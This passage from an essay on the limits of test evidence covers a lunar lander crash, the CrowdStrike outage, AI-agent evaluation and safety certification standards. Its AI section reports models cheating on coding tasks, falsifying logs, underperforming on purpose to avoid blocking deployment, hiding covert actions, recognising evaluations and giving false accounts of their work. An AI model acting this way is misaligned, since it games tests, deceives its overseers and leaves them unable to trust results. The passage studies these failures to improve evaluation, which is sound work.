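In February 2021, the Japanese company ispace completed the critical design review, a formal examination of the detailed design, for its first lunar lander. At that time, the lander was supposed to touch down in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but the company later chose a site inside Atlas Crater. According to SpaceNews, chief technology officer Ryo Ujiie told reporters that ispace made the change to get the most benefit from the mission for itself and the customers whose equipment was on board.

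The lander began its descent on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. It calculated its altitude from its measured movements and compared the result with readings from a laser rangefinder. The two agreed until the lander crossed the rim of the crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the laser reading rose sharply. The software filtered out any reading too far from its own estimate, on the assumption that the sensor had broken. It therefore ignored the laser's correct readings from then on.

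ispace (2023) found that the lander then carried out its entire planned deceleration perfectly, about five kilometres too high. It slowed to less than one metre per second, upright, while its software put its altitude at zero. Covering the remaining distance at that speed would have taken well over an hour. The propellant ran out first, and the lander fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

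ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but it concluded that they had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. It also concluded that changing the landing site after the design review had affected its plan for verification and validation. Software verified against requirements written for one site still has to be validated for another. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the landing software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

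In response, ispace announced changes to the software and a wider range of landing simulations. The findings are the company's own, and nobody independent has publicly confirmed them. However, ispace blamed its own decisions, which a company is unlikely to do without good evidence.

### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. Between releases of the program, CrowdStrike sends out small configuration files that describe newly discovered methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files, Channel File 291, crashed computers in many countries.

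CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the problem to a February 2024 release that introduced a new type of detection. The type's definition listed 21 fields that a file could have Falcon check, but the code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases and a stress test, then sent several files of the new type to customers, all without problems. In the automated tests and the early files, field 21 contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, so Falcon never needed to read the missing value.

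The file of 19 July was the first that required something specific in field 21. Before release, a separate program called the Content Validator passed the file. The validator relied on the same 21-field definition, so it contained the same mistake. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, accessed memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

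Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) reported grounded flights and interruptions to critical hospital care. Some American emergency call centres could still answer calls but had no working computers. In Phoenix, staff wrote down callers' details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of Falcon installations of the affected type were back online.

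The file of 19 July changed the operational profile of every machine that received it, so the months of successful use before July no longer showed how likely a failure was. Suppose the earlier files had run for 30 days on only a million computers. That would be 720 million hours without this failure, and the 3/n bound would limit the failure rate to about 4 in a billion per hour. That bound would not have applied to the new file, and the machines crashed at the next event of the relevant type.

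Microsoft's certification had the same limitation. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows version of Falcon to Microsoft's certification programme, which tests it with the configuration files available at the time. Certification in February or March therefore could not cover a file written in July.

CrowdStrike described six findings and a remedy for each. Its build tools now compare the number of fields in the definition with the number of values supplied, and Falcon checks that it never reads past the end of the list. The company also corrected the validator. Automated tests put a specific value in every field in turn, and CrowdStrike tests each new set of detection rules before release instead of relying on the test it ran when it introduced the type.

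The last remedy was staged deployment. CrowdStrike now sends each update to a small group of machines first and watches for crashes before sending it to more. Customers also have more control over when they receive updates. Staging would not have removed the fault, but it could have confined the damage to the first group, which no test of the file's contents could have done.

### What the evidence left out

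The table sorts the gaps into four kinds: environment (the conditions around the system), integration (the real parts working together), configuration (the settings, data and intended use that apply at the time) and scale (the number of machines exposed at once). A dash means that the published findings describe no important gap of that kind.

| Case | Environment | Integration | Configuration | Scale |
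|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501 | The Ariane 5 trajectory, in the inertial unit's own tests | The real inertial units, in the closed-loop simulations | An alignment function that Ariane 5 did not need | — |
| Starliner | — | Capsule and rocket software, after separation; the real propulsion controller | The jet map for the separated service module | — |
| ispace Mission 1 | The crater rim on the new route | — | The landing site chosen after the design review | — |
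| CrowdStrike | — | The new file, run through the software that reads it | A specific value in field 21 | A trial on a few machines before general release |

Every row involves a difference in configuration. In each case, engineers had good evidence about a configuration very similar to the one they used, such as the same unit on an older rocket or the same software with a different landing site. The difference looked small enough that they assumed the evidence still applied, and they tested that assumption much less than they tested the system itself.

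In all four failures, the tests left out something that someone in or near the project already knew. The Ariane team knew the rocket's trajectory, Boeing knew that the capsule would have to fire its engines after leaving the rocket, and CrowdStrike's definition file listed field 21. Other hazards are impossible to imagine in advance, and they are a good reason to run field trials.

Two of the accidents also involved a safeguard that behaved as designed but took working equipment out of use when it was needed. The Ariane units shut down after an error because the designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. The lander's filter rejected a surprising measurement for a similar reason.

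Ordinary tests may not reveal this weakness, because testers usually check a safeguard by giving it the fault it was designed to handle. Suppose the hospital robot ignores any distance reading that jumps by more than ten metres, since a broken sensor might produce one. The robot would pass a test with a broken sensor. But when a lift door opens onto a long corridor, the true distance jumps from one metre to thirty, and the robot discards a correct reading. The maker would also need to test the robot with surprising readings that are correct.

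Failures that happen together also need separate attention, because a failure rate per delivery or per hour does not reveal them. Ariane's backup unit could not protect against a software error it shared with the active unit. Channel File 291 brought the same fault to millions of machines almost simultaneously, so the organisations that relied on them needed help at the same time. A porter can push one stalled hospital robot aside, but if a faulty map stops every robot the company has sold, all on one morning, its support staff will have to deal with them all at once, and a test of one robot cannot show whether they could.

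### After the repairs

Starliner's later flights show that a repaired system can still develop new faults. It docked with the space station on its second uncrewed flight, on 21 May 2022, according to NASA, but had new technical problems on its first flight with astronauts. NASA gave that flight its highest mishap classification, although nobody was hurt and the crew regained control before docking. Investigators found hardware failures, gaps in qualification and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026).

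ispace corrected the altitude problem, modified the software and chose the approach to its next landing site carefully. Its second lander crashed as well, as reported in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*.

Neither outcome means the original repairs failed, because a repair closes the gap an accident exposed and can leave others open. This supports Littlewood's advice to count only the failure-free running since the last fix. It also suggests that CrowdStrike could be right that the Channel File 291 scenario is "now incapable of recurring" while customers still have little idea how likely a different bad update is.

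### Why accidents cannot give a failure rate

These four cases show in detail how tests can leave out something decisive even when a system passes them. They cannot show how often this happens, because this section includes only systems that failed. Suppose that in one industry 1,000 systems pass their tests and ten then fail in service, while in another 20 pass and ten fail. The failure rates are 1% and 50%, but someone who reads only the accident reports would see ten failures in each industry.

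Successes rarely lead to an inquiry, so accident reports contain very little about the faults that tests and reviews caught. Reading only these reports makes testing look less useful than it is. Ariane 4 flew with the same type of inertial unit and never had this failure, and CrowdStrike's earlier files of the same type worked as planned. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems.

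These cases are unrepresentative in more ways than having failed. Three of the four come from spaceflight, where first flights are unusually risky and failures attract enough attention that full explanations get published. Starliner was also on a test flight, which Boeing and NASA flew uncrewed to find out what was wrong with the spacecraft. The flight revealed two serious errors before anyone's life depended on the software, so it can be seen as a field trial that worked, though an expensive and dangerous one.

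Once investigators know the cause of an accident, they can nearly always name a test that would have revealed it. Before the accident, that test was one of thousands the team could have run, and no project can run them all. Mulholland made this point in Boeing's defence. It is somewhat persuasive for the jet map, which was a detail in a complicated controller, but less so for the decisions to stop a joint simulation before the capsule's first important manoeuvre and to leave a rocket's trajectory out of the tests of its guidance unit.

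To estimate how often systems fail in service after passing their tests, researchers would have to follow every system that passed, including those that worked well. Paired trials do this on a small scale, because the team chooses the scenarios before it knows how the real runs will end.

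## What changes when the tested system is a learned model or an AI agent?

Investigators could trace the Ariane 5 accident to one conversion in the code because programmers had written it and could read it afterwards. A learned model has no comparable line of code to read, because its behavior comes from training. Developers give a neural network many examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the examples.

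Suppose the hospital robot's maker adds two learned parts: a neural network that detects people in the camera images, and an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses each action) that takes typed requests from nurses and books the deliveries. All the limits on evidence for ordinary software also apply to these parts, and several other factors make them harder to test.

### No complete specification

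The function `should_brake` had a written rule, so an engineer could prove that the code followed it. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for "this image contains a person", because it would have to cover every pattern of pixels that a patient under a blanket or behind a trolley might produce. Instead, the maker has a set of labelled example images. The maker can measure how often the network's output matches the labels on images that were not used in training, but this only estimates the network's accuracy from a sample and does not verify the network against a specification.

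Several repository checks also become much weaker. A single image passing through a typical network executes nearly all of its code, so one test can bring coverage close to 100%. Static analysis covers the code but not the weights. Ashmore could try every input to a small program, but that is infeasible for a network that processes images, because the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has about 740,000 digits.

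Formal proof is difficult for similar reasons. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* points out that formal methods for neural networks mostly concern the robustness of a single network. A bank needs other guarantees, such as that its agent never approves a loan above the applicant's permitted debt ratio. Methods for verifying several programs that work together assume fixed rules for moving from one state to the next, but agents built on language models have no such rules and can answer identical messages differently.

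Small changes in the input can alter the result. Blur or fog in the camera images was often enough to send the model car off its track. A language model's input also includes the earlier part of the conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

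Further training can reduce one kind of misbehaviour while increasing another. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares the company's o3 model late in training with the released version. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. In another, where the model might underperform on purpose because a high score would stop its deployment, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. After an ordinary bug fix, a reviewer can read the changed lines and guess which tests to repeat, but retraining can change weights throughout the model, so the reviewer has no comparable guide.

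### Results that depend on the test harness

Testing a language model requires a harness, the software that presents each task, carries out the model's chosen actions and controls what information the model keeps between steps.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

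| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort settings. At the same setting, scores in the two harnesses differ by about 36 to 80 points. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in one harness than with maximum effort in the other.

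Both scores are legitimate, but comparing one with the other is a mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings were retained reasoning and condensed conversations. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its objection is reasonable if customers will use the model with those settings.

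The hospital needs the score for the configuration it will run. If the maker tests the booking agent with full memory and the hospital switches memory off to protect patients' privacy, the maker's pass rate applies to a different system. A similar difference between the tested and operating configurations preceded all four of the failures in rockets, spacecraft and security software.

### Simulated users and real people

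Tests of customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer. Three 2026 studies examined this practice with τ-bench and its successors, in which an agent changes bookings or handles returns under a company's policies. The benchmarks then automatically check whether the agent made the right changes.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the simulated customer. Across 375 tasks and seven simulated customers, the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated customer broke its instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked for it. These violations hardly affected the pass rate, but in successful runs they saved the agent about one action on average, so the agent passed an easier task than the designers intended. The 24.4% is approximate because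 a language model identified the violations and one author checked a small sample.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer across 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were too helpful and too uniform. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people, but the paper attributes this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

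These figures give a minimum for the false clearance risk. If the agent passes 77.8% of tasks with a simulated customer and 63.6% with people, at least 14.2% of tasks pass in simulation and fail with people. That is 18% of the simulated passes, and the true share could be higher because some tasks may fail in simulation and pass with a person. This minimum applies to the simulator with the highest pass rate of the 31.

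The automatic check was unreliable too. Participants judged a third of the conversations that passed it to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of those that failed it to be successes. People can overlook a wrong entry in a database, so their verdicts are not always more accurate than the check. But a pass in this benchmark doesn't mean that the customer got what they wanted.

Simulation can overestimate an agent's success rate on some tasks and underestimate it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, chosen at six levels of difficulty, and ran both the agent and the simulated customers on GPT-4o. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, and 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in every simulated run. Selection could explain part of the second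 result, because a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail five simulated runs in a row about a third of the time. Each level also contained only three tasks.

The same study found that the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Testing with one simulated customer cannot reveal such a difference. The hospital's porters and nurses also write in different ways, and testing with a simulated nurse who types complete, courteous sentences would give the maker little evidence of how the system handles a request sent in abbreviations at four in the morning.

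### Passes gained by exploiting the scorer

An AI agent tries many ways of reaching a goal, and some of them may earn a passing score without completing the task. An ordinary program does not search for weaknesses in its tests in this way.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated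 those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it could reclassify only the cheating it detected.

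The test oracle, the check that decides whether a test passed, is a more serious worry for a hospital when the tested system is an agent. An agent that finds the oracle's weak points will pass tests in exactly the cases where the oracle is wrong, so the hospital cannot correct the result with a fixed allowance for missed failures.

An agent's own account of its work may not be reliable evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) describes checking runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations looked so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong, but the researcher then found that the numbers in them differed from those in the code and that the grader was right.

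### Volkswagen's emissions software

A system can also pass a test because it behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a precedent that didn't involve AI. American regulators measured the exhaust of new diesel cars in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a standard driving cycle. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected tests from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position. The software ran the emission controls fully only during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

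The laboratory measurements were accurate and repeatable, and running more tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on public roads.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model can acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and there is no readable rule for investigators to find.

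### Models that recognise evaluations

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". It matters for readiness because, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, the large AI companies tie decisions about release and safeguards to the results of pre-deployment evaluations.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that extra training had cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the researchers checked whether this affected the result. Covert actions became more common when they removed such remarks from the reasoning and let the model continue, and less common when they inserted similar remarks from another run.

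Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the tests. In a talk about the work, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says the effect was clear but partial, and that nobody fully knows why it was only partial. Many considerations may influence the models' behaviour at once, or removing the visible remarks may not stop the models from recognising the tests.

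OpenAI later looked for the origin of these remarks. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During a stage of o3's training that aimed only at greater capability, with no alignment training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the log scenario, later training reduced the share of runs with reasoning about graders and oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour almost disappeared. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

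The second explanation is plausible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with published weights and found that all of them represent evaluation and deployment differently inside the network, which is separate from whether their text mentions the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

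Anthropic now checks a model's internal activity, as well as its text, for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the November 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts, Anthropic's tools linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot adjust the other results for it.

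Two outside experiments give a rough idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told about a test or monitoring. peralice added one sentence to a task that offers an opportunity to cheat, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, reports a separate study of ten models in which rule-following differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether the prompt suggested monitoring. Both experiments measured how models respond to such statements, so they don't show how often a model recognises a test or monitoring without being told.

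Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

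According to Hsu and Arnesen, the important factor was what each model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the result means evaluators cannot assume that a model behaves at its best when it recognises a test.

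Suppose the maker's booking agent passes 10,000 simulated requests but recognises 99% of them as tests, and never mistakes real work for a test. Only the other 100 passes show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the 3/n upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. Even 3% may be too low, because the requests it failed to recognise may have been the simplest. The maker also cannot be sure of the 99% figure, because the agent may recognise a test without showing it in the text it produces.

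A clean result can therefore be harder to interpret than a bad one. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected it. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Salako and Zhao similarly concluded that, with ordinary software, a very long run of passes can make an assessor suspect the tests.

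### Can a 95% pass rate serve as a certificate?

The June 2026 proposal to approve business agents at a 95% simulated pass rate takes a more confident view. It first argues that the alternatives have weaknesses: monitoring detects harm only after it happens, human approval slows the work and may depend on reviewers without the right expertise, and a language model may not follow its written instructions. Aviation, medical devices and cars have standards that require verification before release, but business agents have none.

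The proposal would fill this gap by generating test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules and having another language model judge the agent's answers. The resulting certificate would apply to one version of the agent and would lapse if the code, the model or the description of the rules changed.

Much of this is sensible. During a trial at a Vietnamese bank, an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, and the simulation gate flagged the cause, a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Blocking agents that score below 80% would also stop some bad ones, because a failed test is strong evidence of a fault. The problem is what an agent is allowed to do after it passes.

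The pass rate gives every scenario the same weight. An agent could fail 50 of 1,000 scenarios, each time by telling a customer that the bank had reported them for suspicious activity, and still be approved. Yet the proposal lists "never disclose" such a report among the properties that must hold in every run, so its approval rule can pass an agent that doesn't meet its own definition of safe operation.

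The 95% rule also sets no minimum number of scenarios, and the suites in the pilot study contained 30 each. An agent that fails one of 30 scores 96.7%, so a fault that only one scenario triggers would not by itself prevent approval. An agent with a true failure rate of 10%, twice the permitted rate, would have an 18% chance of passing a 30-scenario suite.

The pilot gives little support for the label so far. Scenarios generated by the proposed method covered an average of 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements, while the proposal requires 95% coverage for a certificate. These scenarios exposed 40% of the faults deliberately put into agents. Scenarios generated by two other models exposed 51% and 56%. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate.

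The paper describes the two thresholds as illustrative and not yet calibrated against incidents in service, and the gate as a proposed design. It also discloses that one author founded the company behind the platform, and that the same person designed both the rule descriptions and the checklist for judging them.

To justify the label, someone would have to follow approved agents after release. They would need to show that agents scoring 95% cause fewer serious failures in service than agents scoring 85%, and how many they still cause. Paired trials with real staff and customers could estimate the false clearance risk sooner, and human experts could check a sample of the judge's verdicts. Each rule that an agent must never break would need its own failure limit. Passing 95% of a mixed set of scenarios would not be enough for a bank that wanted 95% confidence of fewer than one improper disclosure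 in 1,000 relevant cases. By the 3/n bound, the bank would need about 3,000 relevant scenarios without a failure.

The evaluators would also have to look for signs that the agent behaves differently in tests than in operation, and the certificate would have to list the harness, tools and memory settings used. Without that evidence, an accurate label would omit the word "certified" and give the number of scenarios, the number passed and the test configuration.

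## What does certification require beyond passed tests?

In certification, a body with authority decides whether a defined product, in a defined configuration, is acceptable for a defined use. It considers test results along with other evidence, so an aircraft manufacturer cannot certify its product simply by reaching a pass rate. The body can refuse approval, set conditions or later withdraw its approval.

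Aviation authorities assess software as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it and do not approve it as a stand-alone product. According to the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), software that is dependable in one system may not be dependable in another, as happened when engineers reused Ariane 4's guidance software on Ariane 5.

### What the certifying body examines

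If the maker of the hospital robot applied for a certificate, the certification body would first want a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the robot could harm someone, the possible causes and how serious the harm would be. The robot might hit a patient, block a corridor in an emergency, or take one patient's medicine to the wrong ward. The 10,000 simulated deliveries provide no evidence about the last hazard, because the oracle only checked that the robot arrived on time and touched nothing.

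The maker then writes safety requirements to control each hazard. It links every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests or analysis that support it, a practice called traceability. These links show which requirements are missing tests and which code has no requirement. Such code may be a feature nobody needs, like the alignment function that Ariane 5 inherited.

Traceability cannot correct a badly chosen requirement. Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software was meant to stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air, so its designers had it block reverse thrust unless sensors detected turning wheels. The tyres slid on the wet runway without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the end. The software had met its requirement,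 so a test of that requirement would have passed. Jackson argues that engineers might have spotted the mistake if the requirement had referred to being on the ground instead of to wheel signals.

Someone other than the developer must also check the most important work, because people easily overlook their own mistakes. Depending on the risk, this person may be a colleague, someone from another department or an outside assessor.

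The body also needs to know exactly what it is approving. Configuration control identifies the version of every program, circuit board and data file, and sets rules for which checks to repeat after a change. The build records in a repository are especially useful here.

Certificates usually come with operating limits, such as a maximum speed, load or slope. If the maker has no evidence about ramps, it can apply for a certificate that excludes them. This is a legitimate way to handle missing tests, as long as the hospital can keep the robot off its ramps.

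Certification also requires a named organisation to take responsibility for the product. The organisation must justify its claims about the product, and report and correct serious failures. Passing the tests in a repository doesn't assign these duties to anyone.

### Aviation software under DO-178C

DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Engineers first assess what could happen if the software failed, and the worst outcome determines its level. For Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, the developer must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independent checking. Level D software, whose failure would have a minor effect, has 26 objectives. Many objectives concern plans, requirements, design, reviews and configuration control rather than running tests.

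The developer must base tests on the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. If the tests missed a line, the developer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may serve no purpose. Many software teams instead write an extra test just to execute the line, which raises coverage without explaining why the original tests missed it.

At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. At Level A, the developer must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the robot brakes if there is a person ahead who is either too close or closing fast. Four tests meet the Level A criterion:

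| Person ahead | Too close | Closing fast | Robot brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in whether a person is ahead, and the result changes. The first and third tests isolate "too close" in the same way, and the third and fourth isolate "closing fast". Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, for which MC/DC could need as few as eleven.

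Meeting all 71 objectives still does not produce a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models, on the grounds that the available methods did not give results anyone could have confidence in. The developer of Level A software has therefore taken the greatest prescribed care, but nobody has measured the software to fail less than once in a billion hours.

### General industry and IEC 61508

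IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and several industries have adapted it. It defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that runs continuously, Level 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and Level 4 means less than one per 100 million. Engineers can estimate these rates for hardware from component data. For software, the standard instead recommends development and checking techniques, with stricter recommendations at higher levels.

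A developer can also argue that software is "proven in use" because it has worked elsewhere. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing such systems, explains why this rarely works. Even for Level 1, 99% confidence requires nearly 500,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need more than six months to reach that total, and the maker could not update the software during that time. The other assumptions behind the 3/n bound would also have to hold.

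The chapter recommends a more practical approach for some systems with two channels. Channel A is complicated and does the normal work, while channel B is very simple and can only bring the system to a safe state. For the robot, A might be the navigation software and B a separate circuit that cuts the motors when a bumper touches something.

Testers estimate the probability that A fails dangerously when needed. Assessors use proofs and analysis to estimate the probability that B contains any fault at all. These two probabilities can be multiplied, although the failure rates of two imperfect programs cannot, because a B without faults never fails, however hard the situation is for A. The assessor then adds an allowance, C, for a mistake that defeats both channels:

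probability of dangerous failure = C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

In the chapter's example, each channel has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and C is 1 in 100,000, the lowest figure that assessors in the British nuclear industry accept. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000. More than 90% of it comes from C, so further testing of A would hardly lower the total.

The method also assumes that the system always has a safe state to go to. An industrial press can stop safely, but a robot that stops in a fire doorway may endanger people. The robot's maker could use the calculation for collisions but would need a different argument for blocked corridors.

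### Road vehicles: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Carmakers use several standards because a car can be dangerous in more than one way. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or the hazard gets one of four levels, from A to D, with D the strictest. Unintended steering at high speed gets level D because it could kill people, cars often travel at high speed, and the driver may not be able to correct it in time.

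A car can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned. Low sun may hide a pedestrian from a camera that works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such limitations, along with foreseeable misuse. Engineers must reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. The lunar lander that rejected correct altitude readings failed in a similar way, since its sensor and filter both worked as designed.

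UL 4600, which covers autonomous products including driverless cars, requires the developer to produce a safety case, have it assessed independently, and track measurements in service that could show that an assumption in the case is wrong. It does not set a required number of test miles or a pass mark.

### Tools that replace other work

Developers often use one program to check another, and a faulty checker can miss a fault in the product. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification (evidence that it is fit for its job) if it eliminates, reduces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output. Compilers often need no qualification because developers test the programs they produce. The rules are stricter for tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software than for tools that could only fail to detect one. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also classify tools by the harm their errors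 could do, and ISO 26262 considers how likely someone is to notice those errors.

The same simulator may therefore need very different amounts of evidence for different uses. If the robot's engineers use it to look for bugs but repeat every safety test on the real machine, a simulator error mostly wastes their time. If they use simulated stops instead of real braking tests, the same error could injure a patient. They would then have to show both that the simulator's code is correct and that its braking model is accurate enough.

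CrowdStrike's Content Validator and Boeing's emulator of the Starliner propulsion controller both replaced other work, and both missed a mistake. A language model that judges an AI agent's answers needs the same scrutiny as these tools if its verdict replaces a human expert's.

Manual code review and static analysis also leave doubts. In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) compares manual review with the SPARK Examiner, a static analysis tool. He considers the tool arguably better, but notes that manual review depends on the reviewer's competence and static analysis depends on the tool working correctly.

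### A legal limit on simulation

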